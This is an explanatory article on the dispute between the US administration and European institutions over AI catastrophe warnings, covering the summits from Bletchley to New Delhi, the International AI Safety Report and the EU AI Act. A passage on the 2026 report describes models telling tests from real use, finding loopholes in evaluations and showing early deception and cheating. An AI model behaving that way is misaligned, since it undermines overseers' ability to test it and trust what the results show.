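# The transatlantic dispute over AI risk and the criticism of US leaders for dismissing researchers' warnings

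## Who disagrees with whom, and about what

The US administration and a number of European governments and institutions disagree about researchers' warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and about what governments should do in response. President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" in a post of 14 September 2026, which appears in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Two days later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), repeated the warnings to the European Parliament and backed a slowdown, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

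### The common ground of 2023

The US, the EU, the UK and China all endorsed the same account of AI's dangers at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In total, 28 countries and the EU signed the joint declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The signatories were most worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. They warned that people might deliberately misuse such a model, for instance in hacking or in work with dangerous biology. They also warned of "unintended issues of control", which in its extreme form researchers call loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm"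 in both cases. They were worried partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, so nobody can predict it well.

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to let each country develop its own policies in light of it. The declaration sets no limits on what companies may build, requires no inspections, and recommends regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". American officials who dislike heavy rules can cite that phrase, while European officials can cite the statement that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and best handled through cooperation. Because the declaration imposed few obligations, US policy since 2025 departs from it mainly in its assessment of the risks and its attitude to working with other countries.

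On the second day, ten countries, including the US and Britain, met with the EU and ten AI companies to discuss testing frontier models (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China was not part of this smaller group.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a single 22-word sentence on the danger of AI. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of three leading laboratories, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

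The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might get them talking. The statement is so short that it gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign it. It is good evidence that many leading people in the field thought the risk worth serious attention, but weak evidence of how large they thought it was.

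### Two institutes, five names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. In a statement on the UK Parliament site, the government called it the first in the world and said its job was to build up the public sector's own ability to test AI and research its safety.

The American counterpart to the British institute came out of President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order. Biden's officials placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. For a while the two institutes worked closely. According to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their models. That November it published a first joint evaluation with the British institute, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

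By then the Republican Party had promised to cancel Biden's order. Its 2024 platform called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and advanced "radical left-wing ideas", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month he returned to office. His new order of 23 January (text on Counsel Stack) gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

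Britain and the United States have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department replaced the American one with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Some advocates of testing took this calmly. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the core mission would continue under a new name. In the autumn of 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its own news items still sometimes use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

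The tasks of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) differ from the priorities in the Bletchley Declaration. CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models, but it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control, which the declaration lists alongside misuse, is not among the examples, although CAISI's research blog does cover AI agents that cheat on their evaluations. CAISI is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task with no parallel in the declaration.

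CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

Trump and AI researchers mean different things by "superintelligence". Researchers use the word for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody in this dispute claims that such a thing is already on sale. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and on 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to write it instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, ties the new term to the existing legal definition of AI, so a spam filter that counted as AI before the order now counts as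 Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out the clash with the researchers' meaning. In the order, Trump also describes today's systems as far beyond what the founders of the field envisaged, and still improving. He and the researchers who warn about AI seem to agree, at least roughly, that the technology is becoming very powerful, but they disagree about whether that is dangerous.

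### Three questions that get mixed up

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions: how large the risk is, whether governments should limit AI development, and whether any limits should be international. An answer to one of these settles little about the other two.

The more careful official statements about the size of the risk leave a lot open. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that UK AISI believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. He added that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", the Associated Press (2026) reported. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of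 the House, says that by "hoax" Trump only meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Trump's own wording rules out much more than Johnson's version, which Burnham could accept in full. Johnson's version rules out near-certain doom within a decade, a claim that few signatories of the 2023 sentence need accept, but it leaves open a catastrophe likely enough to plan for.

Whether governments should limit AI development is a separate question, and the word "guardrails" confuses it. Politicians use the word for any limit on AI, from a voluntary standard to a binding law, so two people can both favour guardrails without wanting any of the same limits. Von der Leyen used it to mean the EU's AI Act, which also binds non-European companies that offer models in the EU. The US has no federal law of that kind. Yet the new steps she announced in September were milder than the headlines suggested.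 Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) summarises them as partnerships and a meeting. She offered to support the companies' own efforts at "pacing the frontier", a phrase that AI company staff and chief executives brought into use in 2026 to mean deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability so that safety work can keep up.

The American position is also less absolute than its slogans. Trump maintains that Washington already has ample power over AI companies, so his objection is to additional rules. In its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledges one paragraph later that advanced AI brings new national security considerations that call for coordinated action. A person can consistently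 think the risk is real and new regulation a mistake, or find talk of extinction absurd and still want strict law because of surveillance, job losses or harm to children.

The usual American argument against slowing AI development is that if the US slows down alone, China will catch up, and the world will end up with the same dangerous systems in less friendly hands. That argument has real force against slowing down alone but much less against a joint limit, which would remove the worry if each side could confirm that the other was keeping its promises, a process called verification. Kamala Harris, the former vice president, called in September for an agreement that would include China and cover dangerous uses and testing standards, as EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* reports. She and Trump both see China as a rival but reach opposite conclusions, and much of their disagreement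 must come from whether they think China could be held to a deal.

### What critics mean by "dismissal"

Critics accuse the US administration of dismissing the researchers. The charge covers four different things.

The plainest form of dismissal is denying the risk, as when Trump ridiculed the notion that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". A second is ranking the risk below the race with China, as in his line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a post quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*. A third is refusing international rules, which appears in official policy as well as in posts. CAISI's instruction to resist foreign regulation of American technology is an example, though on paper it covers only "burdensome" rules. The fourth is attacking the motives of those who warn. Trump wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'",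 and in the same post he told "Traitors" to beware.

Denying the researchers' warnings is the only position here that makes a straightforward factual claim, and evidence about AI systems could overturn it. Ranking competition with China above those warnings is a judgement about priorities. Someone who accepted every warning could still make that judgement if they believed that China would build the same systems regardless and that an American lead was the less bad outcome. Opposition to international rules may rest on doubts about enforcement, commercial interest, or both, and the reason can only be judged by looking at the particular rule.

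The attack on motives is the weakest of the four answers to the researchers, because a company can benefit from a warning and still be right. The suspicion behind it has some basis, since companies do sometimes ask for rules that would hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future and no ally of Trump's, distrusts the executives at least as much as he does. In the statement Truthout quotes, she calls them "self-interested billionaires" but argues that people should believe them when they describe their own technology as dangerous.

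### Which Europe

"Europe" is a convenient word for several actors who want different things and have different means of getting them.

The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, including the AI Act, so American complaints about European regulation are usually directed at it. It has no army or intelligence service. The member states vote on those laws, control their own national security, and compete with one another for investment, much of it American. Trump used this competition in his "hoax" post by citing Google's €13 billion deal with Finland on AI infrastructure. A Finnish minister and a Commission official may therefore have different worries after reading the same researcher's warning.

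Britain left the EU in 2020 and has no vote on the AI Act, but it has UK AISI, which tests frontier models. It also leads the G20 in 2027, when Burnham hopes to win signatures for a "Manchester compact" on AI. Norway is also outside the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, so it adopts much of the EU's single-market law without a vote. Its state oil fund is a large shareholder in American technology companies. Norway was not at Bletchley.

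Most of the companies at the frontier of AI are not European. Of the ten that joined the testing talks at Bletchley in 2023, nine were American or had an American parent company, and the tenth was Mistral, of Paris. Von der Leyen has begun to present this as an advantage. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes her argument that Europe can get the most value from frontier technology without developing it, and calls this a major shift from 2025, when the official position was that European AI was essential to the continent's independence.

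That position is awkward for controlling risk, though it may be sound economics. European authorities can set conditions for models in their own market and test whatever the companies agree to show them. But they cannot order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop a training run, which only the US government might have the power to do.

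## The Paris and New Delhi summits and the International AI Safety Report, 2025–2026

The Trump administration first explained its AI policy to other governments at length at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France hosted the summit with India, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance, speaking for the United States, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

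### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and argued that this new industrial revolution would never come if overregulation deterred people from taking risks (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He thought holding back was the larger danger. He said countries would win the future of AI by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

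Vance also argued for distrusting safety rules in general, because the people who ask most loudly for regulation are often those who already dominate the market. He said politicians should ask whether a proposed rule helps the public or the company that wants it. This is a sensible question, but the answer depends on whom the rule covers. A testing requirement that applied only to models costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train would not affect the start-ups and graduate students he said he wanted to protect. He did not show that any particular safety rule favoured incumbents.

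The two EU laws Vance named were not about AI safety either. The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content, and Vance objected that it lets governments police "so-called misinformation". He complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, burdens small firms with endless legal costs and leads some to block European users. He did not mention the AI Act by name, but he warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said that America "cannot and will not accept that".

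Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to stop them from obtaining American chips and models, and told other countries that buying subsidised technology from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He was almost certainly referring to China, though he did not name it, since his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment.

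Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and applied the idea to AI. The comparison fits misuse, where the danger depends on who holds the weapon, but not loss of control, where AI would be dangerous even in the right hands. Vance did not discuss that possibility. He added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters", thus ranking safety below opportunity without denying the risks.

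Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that some of the main themes of Vance's February 2025 speech were roughly what people had expected. Vance said that building trust between countries would take "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI and do not strangle it. He was still open to some kind of international rules, a position that reads differently after the events of the following year.

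### The Paris declaration

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit's declaration with a list of its signatories. They set out six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, so as to narrow digital divides
- making it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation while avoiding market concentration
- shaping the future of work for the better
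- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening cooperation on international governance

They also launched a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use, but none of these measures set binding rules for AI development.

Fifty-eight countries signed the text, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The countries included China, India, Japan, Norway and all 27 EU member states, whose delegations had voted unanimously on 6 February for the EU to endorse it, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries, so a few may have joined late. The United States and the United Kingdom notably did not sign.

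Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign the declaration. He did not mention it in his speech, so the American reasons can only be inferred, but the text contains phrases he would have disliked. The signatories tied AI to the UN's development goals, to gender equality and to a new UN dialogue on AI governance. The only specific AI risks they named were those to "information integrity", and protecting that is close to what Vance had just called censorship.

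Britain's stated reason was nearly the opposite of the American one. Vance found this kind of text too intrusive, while a British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following Washington and said it did not know the American position. Not everyone believed this, and Britain certainly had an interest in pleasing the new administration. Still, the stated reason fits the government's decision, three days later, to put "security" in the name of its AI institute.

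Some of the people most worried about AI thought the declaration was a failure for their own reasons. Yoshua Bengio wrote that the science pointed to major near-term risks, that world leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed its chance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a missed opportunity. He wanted the next one to prioritize the security dangers of advanced AI, the economic disruption it could bring, and the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, a point on which he and Vance agreed.

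The text supports the researchers' complaint. Its passage on trust and safety is three sentences long. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, and promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency. They didn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, all of which had concerned governments at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. A government that took the warnings of 2023 seriously could have refused to sign because of that omission alone.

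### How European leaders replied

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, closed the conference by defending Europe's approach. He called for international governance of AI and a framework of trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. But he had also organised the summit to attract money. He advertised France's nuclear electricity to companies seeking sites for data centres, saying France would not "drill, baby, drill" but "plug, baby, plug", according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

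Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", and that the AI Act was meant to replace many national rules with a single European set. She also promised to cut red tape. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* calls it ironic that Vance's wish for lighter regulation was similar to what European officials were telling the same audience.

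Any split between the United States and Europe at the Paris summit was over content rules, privacy law and who should govern AI internationally. Nobody there proposed restraining frontier AI because it might escape control. The Associated Press described a widening three-way rift at the time, in which the United States wanted a free hand for its companies, Europe wanted strict safety rules, and China was expanding through state-backed firms. The summit fits that account poorly. China signed the European text, Britain did not, and European leaders defended regulation while promising less of it. The declaration they all signed was weak on the dangers researchers had been warning about.

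### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The evidence Bengio had in mind came from the first International AI Safety Report, which he had chaired. The report, a review of research on general-purpose AI, was published on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The governments at the Bletchley summit had asked for it in 2023. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

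More than 100 AI experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) each nominated one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. Governments therefore cannot strike out findings they dislike, unlike delegations negotiating a summit declaration line by line. This also means that a government can back the report as a fair review of the science without vouching for each sentence. Backing it does not commit a government to a policy either, because the report makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026).

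For each risk, the International AI Safety Report describes what studies have found, where experts disagree and which evidence is missing. It doesn't attach the standard confidence levels that the UN's climate panel uses, such as "high confidence" or "very likely". The first edition's bibliography also puts an asterisk beside work from AI companies, and beside preprints whose authors mostly worked for such companies, so that readers can take the companies' interests into account. Describing evidence without standard ratings suits a field with few long series of data, but it makes risks hard to compare and lets politicians quote only the parts of a balanced paragraph that they prefer.

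The two editions define loss of control in almost the same way. The 2025 edition reported a broad consensus that AI systems at the time could not cause it, but found experts sharply divided about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought the possible harm was great enough to justify attention.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 still judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities and found that expert opinion remained divided. It also found that systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously for longer, and that models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in their evaluations.

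That last addition matters most because confidence that today's models cannot escape control rests largely on tests, and the results are less informative if a model behaves differently when tested. Bengio said that this hampers researchers' ability to estimate the risks. He said researchers had read the reasoning that models write out before they answer and established that the difference in behaviour was no coincidence. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article mentions early signs of deception and cheating. None of this shows that loss of control is probable, and a model that cheats on a test is still far from one that nobody can switch off. But the evidence for the reassuring judgement of 2025, which still stood in 2026, had become weaker.

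The International AI Safety Report was firmer about misuse. It found that AI systems now matched or beat experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures for work with viruses, and that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were already using AI in their operations. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. The report judged such measures, overall, to be "improving but insufficient".

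Not all leading scientists accept the more alarming possibilities. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." Someone who shares his view can still accept most of the International AI Safety Report, because it records disagreement about loss of control and gives no single probability for it.

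### The missing American signature

The United States did not back the 2026 edition, though Britain, China and the EU did. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

The administration gave no public reason for the change, and the Commerce Department, which was named in the 2025 edition, did not answer journalists' questions about it. Officials may have objected to the findings, or to international reports in general. The timing gives the second explanation some support, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The administration may also not have wanted its name on a document with "safety" in the title after removing the word from the name of its own institute. The drafts with the American comments might show the reason, but they are not public.

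American support for the first edition in 2025 reveals little about the Trump administration's views, because work on it took place almost entirely under Biden and it appeared nine days after Trump's inauguration. The refusal in 2026 was the first real decision that Trump's officials made about the report. Its practical effect was small because the work went ahead without them, and Bengio said only that wider consensus is better. But it meant that the country where most frontier AI companies are based no longer joined other governments in accepting even a description of the risks, in a document that contained no policy recommendations.

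### Kratsios in New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In his speech, he said "We totally reject global governance of AI," a position he said the administration had stated many times before (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

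Kratsios argued that governance should serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He saw international bodies as either symbolic or taking away a nation's right to decide for itself. He said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance that the world had left unused for decades because of fear. He also argued that rules made in the name of safety centralise power and so raise the danger that governments will use AI for tyranny.

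The nuclear comparison can also support the other side. Countries that built reactors accepted inspections by an international agency, which the United States did much to create, because they did not trust one another with nuclear material. Fear may have held back nuclear power, but nobody seriously blames the inspectors for that. The objection about tyranny is stronger. A world body with the power to inspect every large computing centre would be dangerous if captured, and anyone who proposes one has to explain how to prevent that. The objection is much weaker against shared testing standards or a joint review of the evidence.

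Kratsios supported some regulation. He said that people would trust AI only if policy protected them, and that the administration wanted to help Congress write a national framework covering children, copyright, workers and censorship. He preferred rules for particular uses and industries to rules for AI in general. He also announced an industry-led American initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These positions suggest that he objected to rules made between governments, but he welcomed other countries using standards written by American companies.

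Kratsios also wanted those countries to buy American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a delegation that included under secretaries from the State and Commerce Departments. He offered loans for developing countries and a branch of the Peace Corps to help them use AI. "Real AI sovereignty", he argued, means owning and using the best technology available without waiting to build everything at home. This is reasonable economic advice for most countries, but he also reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed a Biden-era rule that put India in a second tier of customers for AI exports. That reversal suggests that this kind of sovereignty depends a good deal on who is president of the United States.

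### Why Washington could sign the New Delhi declaration

AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted that Kratsios spoke on Friday 20 February, before the leaders' declaration came out. The declaration appeared the next day with the United States among its endorsers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87 countries, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives a slightly higher total. Britain, China, Russia, Iran and every EU member state also endorsed the declaration.

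The administration rejected global governance on Friday and signed a global declaration on Saturday. It could do both because the New Delhi declaration contains almost none of what Kratsios complained about in his speech, much of which was in the Paris declaration.

| What Kratsios objected to | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's dialogue on AI governance and its "atmosphere of fear" | Signatories reaffirm their commitment to it and to a UN scientific panel | Neither appears |
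| "Obsessions" such as climate and equity | AI "sustainable for people and the planet"; gender equality; human rights | Energy efficiency; affordable access to AI |
| A focus on safety and speculative risks | "Safe" is one aim among several, with a short passage on trust and safety | "Secure, trustworthy and robust"; the word "safety" does not appear |
| Centralised control | "Coordination in international governance" | "Respecting national sovereignty"; "industry-led voluntary measures" |

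Governments give up nothing by signing the document, which is short but uses the word "voluntary" ten times. For most of the initiatives it lists, including a charter on access to AI and a collection of successful uses, the signatories only "take note", which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that something exists without promising to support it.

The evidence doesn't establish that Washington dictated these changes. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper that circulated among EU delegations, contains a revised draft from 10 February with essentially the final wording, so any American demands must have come before then. India also had its own reasons to prefer a text about access and growth. It wanted as many signatures as possible, including those of the United States and China, and it shares the American dislike of rules that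 could slow its technology industry. India may have written the declaration it wanted and found that the United States would accept it.

New Delhi was the first summit in the series since Bletchley at which the United States, Britain, the EU and China all signed the same text. They agreed on it by leaving out the concern about frontier AI risks that had brought them together at Bletchley. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported that critics found the text too generic to protect the public. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) treats the American signature as a sign of a worldwide move towards voluntary measures.

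Britain's signature is harder to explain than America's. Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration on the grounds that it was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. Yet it endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains nothing about global governance and only a few general phrases about security. Either British priorities had changed within a year, or the US refusal to sign in Paris had influenced Britain more than Downing Street admitted.

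The EU also accepted the thinner text, with no public sign of reluctance. In the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, welcomed the summit as an opportunity to show Europe's progress towards becoming an "AI Continent". According to an article in Lawfare, the G7, which includes France, Germany, Italy and Britain, made the same change, taking up AI safety for a time and then scaling it back in favour of messages about prosperity. The Trump administration went further than its allies and was much ruder about it, but in February 2026 they were moving in the same direction.

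## The EU AI Act and American objections to it

The AI Act is binding law, unlike the Paris and New Delhi declarations. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### How the Act reaches American companies

Article 2 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices. Similarly, an American carmaker must meet EU rules for the cars it sells in Germany but not for those it sells in Ohio. But an AI laboratory usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a European requirement about testing that model can also change what American customers get, which matters to Washington. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence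 or national security purposes.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total measures the computing used in training.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and, on request, give the documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build products on it. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt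 from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk".

These basic duties have little to do with the warnings about catastrophe, since a company could fulfil all four even if its model helped people make biological weapons.

### Extra duties for models with "systemic risk"

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*), a hundred times the threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10²⁵. Running continuously, 10,000 such chips would take nearly twelve days, which is feasible for a large laboratory but not for a university group.

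A provider can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computing in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. It needs this flexibility because computing is only an indirect measure of danger, and as developers find more efficient methods, later models can do the same things with less of it.

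*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by "adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU has therefore made it a legal duty to address the concerns shared at Bletchley.

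These duties are still fairly mild. The Act sets no ceiling on how capable a model may be and requires no licence before release. The authorities also depend heavily on what providers report about their own models.

### The code of practice and its signatories

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with "state of the art" methods but does not specify which methods qualify. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice, which it published in three chapters on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

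Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. Providers that don't sign must use "alternative adequate means" to satisfy the Commission that they comply.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe. TechInformed noted that no company based in China was among the first signatories.

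Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta refused to sign any of the code but must still obey the Act itself. According to Euronews (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

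Apart from Meta, the best-known American developers accepted the chapter that deals with the researchers' warnings. xAI's choice suggests that it found the terms on copyright and disclosure harder to accept.

### Washington's letter against the code

The US government opposed the code before it was finished. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the draft as it stood, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter.

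In the letter, the Mission complained that "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and asked for changes "to better enable AI innovation" (quoted in a press article reposted by the blog slowaroundthesun, 2025). According to the article, many of the complaints had already come from American technology executives and lobbyists. Kaplan had announced in February that Meta would not sign the version then in circulation, and he made nearly the same complaint about the code's scope in July.

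The Mission's first point proves little by itself, because any code that explains how to carry out a general duty will contain things that the law does not. The worry behind it is more reasonable. If the authorities judge every company by a voluntary code, the code becomes close to a rule that no parliament voted for. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives this worry some support in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". A company like Meta is therefore free to choose its methods, but perhaps not to ignore a chapter it thinks goes too far.

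American companies did not follow their government's lead. An EU official told Euronews (2025) in May that they were "very proactive" and that their attitude to the code had not changed with the administration. The official had an interest in saying so, but the American signatures on the code that summer support the claim. A company that wants European customers has to comply with the Act anyway, and the code is the easiest way to do so.

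The companies had also helped to shape the text. Campaigners found that civil society groups, publishers and small firms had only limited access to the drafting and, in workshops, could do little more than vote on questions and comments with emojis, according to a report covered by Euronews (2025). Some of what Washington wanted may therefore have reached the code through the companies' lobbying.

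### Trade pressure, and the different quarrel over platforms

The American government also treats the AI Act as a barrier to trade. Every year the Office of the United States Trade Representative publishes a report on foreign measures that hold back American exports. The technology trade group NetChoice (2025) praised the 2025 edition for criticising both the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms. NetChoice had accused the Biden administration of failing to defend the industry in the previous edition.

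Being listed in that report can have consequences. St. Louis (2026) recalls in *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* that Trump waved a copy when he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs in April 2025. St. Louis, who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, accuses him of using tariff threats to bully countries into trade agreements that target many of the policies in the report. The Supreme Court has since ruled those tariffs illegal, but the government still has other trade powers.

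The EU and the United States reached a trade deal, the Turnberry Agreement, in 2025. In May 2026 USTR welcomed the EU's progress on removing import duties but said that Brussels also had to deal with "non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters", according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). That phrase could cover the AI Act, though it does not name it.

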